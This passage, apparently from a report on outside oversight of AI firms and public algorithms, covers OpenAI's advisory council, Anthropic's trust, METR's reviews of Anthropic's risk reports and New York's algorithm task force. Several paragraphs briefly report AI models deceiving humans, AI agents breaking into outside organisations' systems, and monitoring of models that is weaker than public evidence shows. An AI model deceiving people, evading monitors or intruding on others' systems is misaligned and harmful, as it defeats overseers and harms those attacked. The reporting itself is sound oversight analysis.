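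OpenAI told the members that it planned to proceed despite their concerns. It is unclear from the published summaries whether it told them this before or after they objected. The company limited the feature to text, with no erotic images, audio or video, and a spokeswoman said it would encourage users to seek real-world relationships. Nobody has reported whether either precaution came from the council.

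Some employees shared the members' worries, warning of compulsive use, conversations drifting towards more extreme material, and users giving up real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, had also raised concerns about the plan and lost her job soon afterwards. According to TechRadar, OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false".

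### From postponement to indefinite hold

At the start of March OpenAI postponed adult mode again. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", such as the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI still intended to release the feature. The public did not yet know that the council had objected.

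The Journal reported this on 16 March and promoted the story by saying that adult mode was "freaking out its own advisers", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Advisers Alarmed as ChatGPT May Soon Let Users Have Erotic Conversations*. OpenAI then still hoped to launch the feature in about a month, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*.

On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company confirmed this the next day and said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

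OpenAI delayed the feature in early March but still planned to launch it within weeks. It put the feature on indefinite hold only at the end of the month. Some reports conflate the two decisions. The Decoder describes the early one as indefinite, and NDTV presents the delay as a response to the council.

OpenAI has not formally cancelled adult mode. In early September it still had no launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). There has been no sign of a launch since.

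Testing has also supported the members' worry about minors. In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that should switch on automatically when the software judges a user to be under 18. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested it for a week with accounts registered to adults, sending 982 prompts with signs that the user was a teenager. Some plainly stated that the user was 13, which is about as clear a signal as a user can give. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but did not move the accounts into the teen version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. The test cannot provide an error rate to compare with the earlier 12%, because the software also uses signals such as an account's age and history, and the testers' accounts may not resemble those of real teenagers.

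### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI missed its December date before the January briefing, so the council's advice could not have caused the first delay. The private warning may have contributed to the second delay, in early March, but it had not led OpenAI to give up the feature. Publicity about the advice could not have contributed, because the Journal had not yet published its story.

Technical trouble probably mattered throughout. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. When they trained on sexual material, the models also generated illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out, The Next Web reported. The age software was also still making mistakes. The Financial Times gave an error rate of about 10%, close to the Journal's 12%, though the two papers may have measured different things. These problems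 explain why OpenAI had nothing ready to launch, but not why, in the second half of March, it went from a launch in about a month to no launch date.

By then the plan also looked like a poor business decision. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the Financial Times. In the week it shelved adult mode, the company also closed its video app Sora and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), the research centre CSET's summary of an Axios article, links the decision to a wider move towards business tools. OpenAI might have cut adult mode as part of that move even if the council had never met.

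Lawsuits made the risk easier to estimate. OpenAI faced at least eight claims that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had already combined several mental health cases into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers had said they would file more. In October, eight state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, as The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reported. Those suits came too late to affect the March decision, but they are a good reason not to reverse it.

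The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI finally gave. Research on emotional attachment would directly address the members' first objection, whereas in early March the company had talked only about priorities. But employees and investors had raised the same two concerns, dependence and access by minors, according to Business Today (2026), so the decision-makers may have heard the argument from any of these groups. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, another account of the Financial Times story, credits investors and employees and doesn't mention the advisers.

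The most likely explanation is that adult mode was already unfinished and not very valuable, and the Journal's story made it more embarrassing to continue. The council deserves some credit, mostly for what happened after its advice became public. OpenAI might well have overridden the same advice about a finished product that earned a lot of money.

### What the leak changed

Confidentiality had helped the members in some ways. OpenAI could show them a product before release, and they could speak more bluntly than in a press statement. The company could also have changed its mind without appearing to lose an argument. OpenAI employees who opposed the feature and knew about the meeting could point to eight experts who agreed with them.

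But a company can easily ignore private advice. On 27 February, after the unanimous objection, OpenAI wrote publicly that it was working closely with the council's experts on a different safety feature. Readers had no way of knowing that the same experts opposed a product the company was still preparing.

After the leak, OpenAI could no longer launch the feature without people knowing that its own advisers had warned against it. Journalists could ask about the 12% error rate and get an answer on the record. Lawyers for a future victim would know that a warning existed and roughly when the company received it, which would help them demand the documents. The council had no power to bring this about itself. The leak showed the public what advisers had told the company, whereas the earlier leak at Meta had shown the Oversight Board what the company had failed to tell it about cross-check.

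Leaks are a poor substitute for a right to publish. Outsiders have the members' conclusion, two reasons and one memorable phrase, but no minutes or written opinion. They cannot tell what evidence members saw, or whether any safeguards would have changed their minds. Axon's former board members answered such questions in their report on the Taser drone. Advisers also can't count on a newspaper being interested. This story was easy to interest newspapers in because it involved sex and suicide, but a unanimous objection to some dull change in how ChatGPT remembers its users might never have been reported.

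After a leak, a company may also share less with its advisers. Nobody has publicly identified the Journal's sources, who could have been employees rather than council members, but OpenAI could restrict the council's access either way.

### Quieter influence

None of the members seems to have discussed the dispute in public, and none is known to have resigned over it, whereas most of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company ignored its advice. They may have fallen into Thomson's effectiveness trap, or they may have been waiting to see whether OpenAI would go ahead with the launch. Because the launch was put on hold indefinitely, they never had to decide whether to speak out or resign.

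OpenAI credits the council or its individual members with several smaller changes. Before the council formally began, some of its future members helped the company decide which parental controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. Later the council advised on Trusted Contact, which lets an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. When OpenAI introduced the feature, De Choudhury called it "a step forward to human empowerment". The doctors' network and outside organisations had also worked on it. In these cases, members were helping to improve features the company already wanted, which is easier than stopping one. All these accounts come from OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell how much the council changed.

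One council member, Johansen, had become OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), and so can no longer judge the company as an outsider. Hiring critics can silence them, but it can also give them more control over products than a seat on an advisory council would.

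By June, OpenAI's page about the council listed only six of the original eight members. Johansen's new job probably explains one absence. Przybylski was also missing, and neither he nor OpenAI appears to have publicly explained why.

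## METR's review of Anthropic and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's well-being council had no right to publish its advice and no power over the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two outside checks, each with one of these powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's directors, but the public knows little about how it uses that power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cannot make Anthropic do anything, but it publishes reviews of the company's safety claims. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but sharply criticised the evidence Anthropic had offered.

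### The trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 with five seats for people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four people who held seats in late October 2026, when the fifth was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who joined that month.

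Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company can influence the choice but does not make it. The weight given to its opinion is not public.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four is known mainly for AI safety work. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024 for a government job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may not be enough, because trustees do more than pick directors. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, they also advise Anthropic's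 leaders on major decisions about AI risk.

The trust's formal power comes from a single special-class share, which earns no money but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. That number was due to grow to a majority as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust now controls four of seven seats. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

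Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei, who breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. The trustees still had the right to fill a majority of the seats, but for more than four months their appointees lacked a majority of the votes, which the trustees could have restored with one appointment.

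The trust's only publicly known use of its power is appointing directors. Nobody has reported that it removed a director, or that its directors outvoted Amodei. It may have had more influence in private, because Anthropic has to warn it before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. As loops reads the charter, the trust has a weaker power than that, with advance notice and the chance to act through its directors. On a tied board, those directors could not stop anything that Amodei supported.

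### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic says the trust is meant to fill a gap in company law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but only shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company of this kind, so the public cannot make them weigh its interests against profit. The trust is meant to give the power to replace directors to people who have nothing to gain from a higher share price. In 2023 Anthropic called the arrangement experimental and, for that reason, allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

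Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be. loops found no such provision in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A second private document, a voting agreement, may restrict whom the trust can appoint. Two members of Meta's Oversight Board have called the trust almost completely opaque, and a large part of the reason is that these documents are private.

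According to the registration statement of 26 October, Anthropic's seven co-founders will jointly own a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Employees get a separate class of stock with votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from these rules that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

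The trust is therefore well protected from outside investors who want faster profits, but much less protected from the founders, who run the company it is meant to check. In a serious dispute, the employees might decide the outcome, because they would have a vote and could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They may care more about safety than an investment fund does, but many also own shares whose value depends on growth.

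The trust's majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard, reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee is better insulated from management, since both its members, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, came from the trust.

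### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped such unilateral commitments. Under the previous version, changes needed approval from the board, which had to consult the trust first, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. Neither Anthropic nor the trustees have published what the trust advised, and no director is reported to have lost a seat over the change.

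According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei has defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He argues more broadly that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. As evidence that Anthropic still makes sacrifices, he says it had its Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

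The trustees may have agreed with Amodei, in which case the trust did its job and came to a debatable conclusion. They may also have objected and lost, or never looked closely. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, and the difference matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on the trust.

Mowshowitz lists the trust, the chief executive and the board among those who can veto big advances in capability under Version 3.0, though he warns that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time. Anthropic (2026) also plans to publish a public benefit report every year, and the first one ends with a commentary from the trust. If the trustees ever disagree with the company about a pause, they could say so there.

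### The terms of METR's reviews

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. It is vaguer about outside review. Anthropic will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public review of these reports, which leaves the company to choose the reviewer and the timing.

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report as practice for later obligations, along with a review by its own staff and another by METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, and its staff answered questions in writing and in interviews.

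The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, followed much the same pattern. METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text, received the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It also had some evidence of its own, from measuring how long a task the model could complete. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. The order of events suggests that METR's comments prompted at least some of Anthropic's changes.

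METR was harsher in May 2026. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Anthropic again planned revisions, and METR (2026) committed to publishing a further review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinions, a sensible precaution when the revisions were only promised.

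METR is funded mainly by donations. Its policy is not to take payment from AI companies for evaluating them, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The May verdict is good evidence that Anthropic does not control METR's conclusions, though the company does control which of its confidential information METR may publish. METR addresses this by telling readers whether the omissions matter. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

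### The October 2026 review

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a longer risk report on Claude Mythos 5 and a model it was using only internally. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI behaviour that goes against what people intend) from "very low" to "low".

METR published its conclusions on 20 October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well. A company that relies on its models' limited capabilities has to keep checking them, because every new model is supposed to be more capable than the last.

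METR also criticized how Anthropic had reached its rating, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would also have produced a rating of "low" for a more dangerous model, readers can learn very little from the rating.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was the review's most useful finding for outsiders. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit the examples, since a detailed account of a monitoring failure could help someone repeat it. But omitting such accounts will tend to remove a company's worst failures from its public reports and leave in the reassuring results. METR could correct that impression by publishing its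 conclusion without the examples. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may learn just as much in private, but it does not publish its conclusions.

Anthropic can still benefit from the review, because it can truthfully say that an independent organisation agrees the risk is low. Even Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, headed his discussion by saying that METR questioned the method but affirmed the conclusion, and hurried readers will mainly remember that METR agreed with the conclusion.

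Anthropic revised its reports after METR's reviews in the spring, but it is not known to have made a comparable revision or replied publicly in detail after the October review. It had already offered outsiders more access in September, when Amodei said evaluators such as METR could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and how well aligned its models were. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a commitment to accept such evaluators whatever competitors do, but to slow development only if the whole industry does.

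METR published a second investigation in November. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If, as in the October reasoning, the risk is low because capabilities are limited, faster progress shortens the time it will stay low.

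Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the findings with Anthropic's own policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". O'Brien and Li's villagers used the same method when they quoted the authorities' own rules back at them. But readers could not fully check the argument because Anthropic had removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could only warn them that the cuts included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. In its spring report on four companies, it had disclosed the opposite.

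### METR's ties to Anthropic

In September METR began an eight-week investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece from a conservative outlet, argued that METR was too close to Anthropic. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano led, and Christiano had been Amodei's colleague and housemate.

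Although the article's talk of "globalist" values is partisan, the personal ties it describes are real, and it missed some. Christiano was once a trustee of Anthropic, and Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR that same month. METR's record counts against simple favouritism. In May it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one conclusion, and in October it agreed with another but criticised the evidence for it. Shared blind spots among people who have worked together for years are harder to rule out. Adding reviewers from other backgrounds would help, as would publishing enough evidence for outsiders to check.

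### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A reviewer with full access still needs employees who know where the evidence is and are willing to explain it. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR staff and a Redwood Research employee working with them spend six days in its offices. Their main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

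Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge. The only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put the reason in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

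Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing materials.

OpenAI gave a different account, first telling the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*). People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation. On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*,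 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not explain what else had happened (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may know of a serious breach that it cannot describe without making it worse, and the researchers have an obvious interest in an explanation that makes them look better. But OpenAI could have given them a specific reason in private, and by Korbak's account it did not. Either way, the next employee assigned to help METR knows that the last one lost his job and says he never learned which conversation was the problem. It would be sensible for the new employee to volunteer less, and METR would find that hard to detect because it cannot ask about documents it does not know exist.

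The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly supported open discussion and safety auditing. Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. It has not done so, at least formally. In November, OpenAI agreed to have four organisations, including METR, work inside the company. The committee has not publicly answered the letter.

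### The conditions reviewers want

Evaluators have tried to agree on common terms so that none has to bargain alone. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that includes METR, published a standard that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. In September 2026, it published a letter on embedded evaluators, who work temporarily inside a company, as METR did at OpenAI.

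METR has had good access at Anthropic, where it has read unredacted reports and questioned the people who wrote them. Transparency has been less reliable, as the November cuts showed. Not being paid helps METR stay independent, but it still needs an invitation. A company that disliked a review could decline the next one, and under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy it would be hard to say exactly which promise the company had broken. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that staff who talk to evaluators also need protection. A written record of what they may share would protect both them and a company with a genuine complaint.

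The US government has meanwhile backed a different kind of reviewer, the outside auditor. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to form internal safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards for checking some of those controls.

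The Accord's main advantage is that it commits six companies to an audit by the same date, whereas METR's reviews have depended on which company was willing and which section of a report it wanted examined. But a company that hires its auditor can also replace it, which gives the auditor a commercial reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but the law counters it with regulators and liability to investors, neither of which a voluntary accord provides.

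If the auditors are allowed to publish their findings, people can compare them with METR's. An auditor who checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures could approve a risk report that METR considers inadequate, without either being wrong. In October METR asked the harder question of whether those procedures would reveal a dangerous model.

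## Local committees in New York and the West Midlands

A government can choose what its committee sees, just as Anthropic chooses to show METR its confidential reports. In 2018 New York City set up a task force to advise on the algorithms city agencies used, but for most of the next 18 months officials did not let it examine any of them. West Midlands Police, in England, takes proposals for new tools to a committee before officers use them. Both bodies could only advise, so comparing them gives some indication of the value of access, though they also differed in size and subject.

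### How a disclosure bill became a task force

The New York task force grew out of a much stronger bill. Richardson (2019) recounts the bill's history in *Confronting Black Boxes*, a shadow report written as an unofficial counterpart to the official one. James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, could not answer constituents who asked how agencies' software had reached decisions about them. In August 2017 he introduced the bill, which would have made agencies publish the source code of such software and let the public test it. At a hearing that October, city officials doubted that the bill was workable and worried that it would expose the city's computers to attack and help people game the systems.

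A later draft of the bill would have made the mayor publish a list of every automated decision system in use, with its purpose. It also would have required the city to plan how to release technical information about each system or explain why it could not, and it created a task force. After further negotiation, the council dropped all the disclosure requirements and kept only the task force. The council passed the bill 47 to 0, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature. The task force's outside members then spent more than a year asking for information that the earlier draft would have made public.

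Local Law 49 defined an automated decision system as a computerised algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions". The task force had 18 months to recommend how the city should choose which systems to regulate, explain the systems' decisions to the people affected, test the systems for discrimination and help anyone they harmed. It also had to advise on publishing information about the systems and on archiving them. The law gave members no power to demand documents, and it let the mayor or the chair keep them out of meetings that dealt with legally protected, police or proprietary information. Under the law, agencies could ignore the recommendations.

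De Blasio appointed the task force in May 2018. Its final report (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019) listed 17 members and three chairs, all unpaid. The chairs were city officials, and six members worked for agencies that used or might use algorithms, including the police and the education department. The other 11 members were outsiders and held a majority of the seats. They came from universities, civil rights groups, the technology industry and elsewhere. A coalition of advocates had recommended several of them to the mayor, including Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University.

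### The missing list

Albert Fox Cahn took part in the task force in 2018 on behalf of a Muslim civil rights group and later described the experience to the council. City staff with no seat on the task force, rather than its majority, drove the process from the start, according to *Statement of Albert Fox Cahn, Esq.* (Cahn and O'Sullivan, 2019). The staff often set the agenda and asked members to approve plans and wording that officials had already settled. For much of the first year, a private foundation, also without a seat, drafted language for members to ratify. The city phased out the foundation after members complained.

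Members spent most of the autumn and winter arguing about what counted as an automated decision system. They also made progress on an "ADS Card", a set of questions for the people who built or ran a system. The answers could have given members comparable facts about each algorithm without requiring its source code, but the city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019.

The dispute became public on 4 April 2019, when the council's technology committee held a hearing on the task force's progress. Jeff Thamkittikasem, one of the chairs and director of the Mayor's Office of Operations, revealed that the city did not plan to give the task force or the public a list of its systems. The chairs admitted that members had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any New York system.

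Two sitting members testified against how the city was running the task force. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, and Solon Barocas, who studies fairness in machine learning at Cornell and Microsoft, said members had repeatedly asked for examples and received none. Only the day before, the city had suggested that it might provide two, without giving a date. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, warned that a report based on hypothetical cases would be useless in practice. They said they did not know why the city had dropped the cards, and complained that nobody explained how it made decisions about the task force.

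Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to amend Local Law 49 so that task force members could demand them. They also asked for more time if the city needed it to collect the information. This was rightful resistance of the kind O'Brien and Li described, because it appealed to the law's purpose and to a body with authority over the law. The council was a good ally because it had written the law and could change it, and its committee already had doubts about the task force's progress.

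Others at the hearing backed them. Haven and Selbst (2019), in *Open Algorithms Law*, asked the council to make sure the task force got details of the systems that particular agencies used. Cahn said that without a full list the task force would be "nothing more than an academic exercise". He also asked that the final report record members' competing positions, because he expected an artificial consensus otherwise.

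### The city's reasons

Officials had two main arguments for withholding information. The first was that the law's definition was too broad. Read literally, it covered a clerk adding up a spreadsheet column or an employee searching the internet before making a decision. A full inventory under that definition would have been enormous and mostly pointless.

The difficulty of defining the systems did not justify withholding every example. The software that assigned children to high schools was clearly worth examining, even without a perfect definition. A week after the hearing, AI Now published its own chart of algorithms in use in New York, compiled from news reports and other public documents, so the city could have given its own task force at least a partial list. Some members also distrusted a narrower definition because it could exclude systems that mattered. A simple formula that decides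 who receives benefits can do more harm than a sophisticated model that predicts potholes. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, Whittaker argues that what a tool is used for should decide whether it counts, so even a spreadsheet could qualify.

The city's second argument was confidentiality, on grounds of privacy and security. The official report added that some information might be proprietary or legally protected. These are better reasons for keeping a system's details from the public than for keeping its existence from an official task force. Stoyanovich and Barocas accepted that privacy and security mattered, but said members could weigh them only if they knew the facts of an actual system. The city could have shown members redacted documents or briefed them in private, and the law explicitly allowed restricted meetings.

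Secrecy was a particular problem with the police. The AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019) includes testimony from Ángel Díaz of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. The centre had asked the police for records on software that predicts where crime will happen, and sued when they refused. It took a little over a year to get a court order and almost another year to get some of the documents. Even then, the centre did not fully understand how the system worked. Díaz hoped the task force could do better. The task force had a police official as a member, but no more power to demand the documents than the Brennan Center had before it sued.

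### What the members got

The complaints had some effect. The city developed a procedure for legal review, and members eventually examined four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. Officials made the first offer a day before the hearing, which suggests that they wanted something to tell the council. Richardson gives a less favorable account, in which many agencies resisted or provided only selective information about one system. She cites press articles from April and September 2019 for this, so she may not have known about the later examples.

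The task force also held two public forums that spring, which it had announced a week before the hearing. At the first, on 30 April, the chairs cut the time for public comment by half an hour after the audience began asking pointed questions. By the second, on 30 May, the coalition of advocates had learned to end each statement with a question. The chairs answered at first, but then other members gave their own answers, and the audience could see that the task force disagreed about the chairs' new checklist for identifying automated systems. The forums let outside members contradict the chairs in public without calling a press conference.

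The public also gave the task force specific cases to work on. AI Now pointed out that families could appeal against a high school place only on a few set grounds, such as medical hardship, which did not include mistakes by the matching software. An error had recently led one sought-after school to reject 144 students it should have accepted. AI Now asked the task force to recommend an immediate change to the appeals procedure. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, wanted the city to stop feeding algorithms with police data that came from discriminatory practices. It also wanted agencies to have to prove that their data was sound, instead of leaving residents to prove that it was biased.

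### The official report

The task force published its report on 19 November 2019. Members had collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and one another, and kept the ones they could agree on. They advised the city to create a central office, called an "Organizational Structure" in the report, to write guidelines for agencies and decide which systems deserved the most attention. Agencies would report on the most important systems and, where the law allowed, publish some of that information. The office would also develop ways to test for unequal effects and run a website where residents could ask about a decision.

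These proposals were sensible, but the report does not apply any of them to an actual system. It names the four departments that provided examples but does not describe the systems or what members learned from them. It does not propose a fix for the school appeals procedure or any limit on police data. On archiving, one of the six subjects in the law, it mostly explains why the task is difficult.

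The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force acknowledged in its report that reaching consensus sometimes meant choosing a more general recommendation over a specific one. Some members wanted the central office to have enforcement powers, and some wanted agencies to disclose detailed facts about each system, including why they used it and how well it worked. Others objected. In effect, any determined group could block a proposal, including the agencies that would have had to obey it. Cahn had asked for the competing positions to appear in full, but the report presented them only as the views of "some members".

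A city spokeswoman told MuckRock that the report reflected "overwhelming consensus" on the main recommendations, which was almost guaranteed by the way the report was put together. A critic interviewed for WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) said that the report could have been written without a task force. That is a little unfair, given the report's proposals for a central office, but the report was largely abstract, as Stoyanovich and Barocas had predicted in April that the work of a group without real examples would be.

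### The shadow report

AI Now published *Confronting Black Boxes* on 4 December, 15 days after the official report. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's policy research director, edited contributions from researchers and civil rights lawyers. Cahn was a contributor, and Whittaker endorsed the report, identifying herself as a member of the task force. It gives a history of the task force, with links to letters, testimony and transcripts, and makes the kind of specific recommendations that the official report avoided. It does not reply to the official report point by point, because its contributors wrote it before they had seen that report.

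Under its proposals, an agency would have 20 days to explain an automated decision to anyone who asked, or five business days if the decision concerned something urgent such as public benefits. An agency that found a system to be harmful or discriminatory would have to stop using it at once if staff could do the job without it. Otherwise, the agency would have to redesign the system with help from the people the system had harmed. Suppliers would have to document their data and tests as a condition of the contract. The police would have to publish a list of their systems and refuse contracts that prevented outside audits.

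Richardson also recommended that future task forces have legal authority to obtain information about every system, without special exemptions, and money to pay outside members and hire experts. New York's volunteers had neither the authority nor the money. If a task force could not study every algorithm, Richardson suggested that it choose a representative few, which would have answered the city's complaint about spreadsheets.

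The shadow report's contributors were campaigners, some with a personal stake in the dispute, so their judgement of the city's motives deserves some caution. Their history is more reliable, because much of it rests on public records and the official report confirms the main disagreements. *“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (PoliticsNY, 2019) noted that the two reports differ most over public involvement. The official report describes a "robust" programme with events in all five boroughs. Richardson says that the city never advertised the summer meetings on the task force's website, and that one in Queens drew few people. The contributors knew a great deal about how the city had withheld information, but they still knew little about the systems themselves, because a shadow report could not make up for the missing access.

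### From the task force to the GUARD Act

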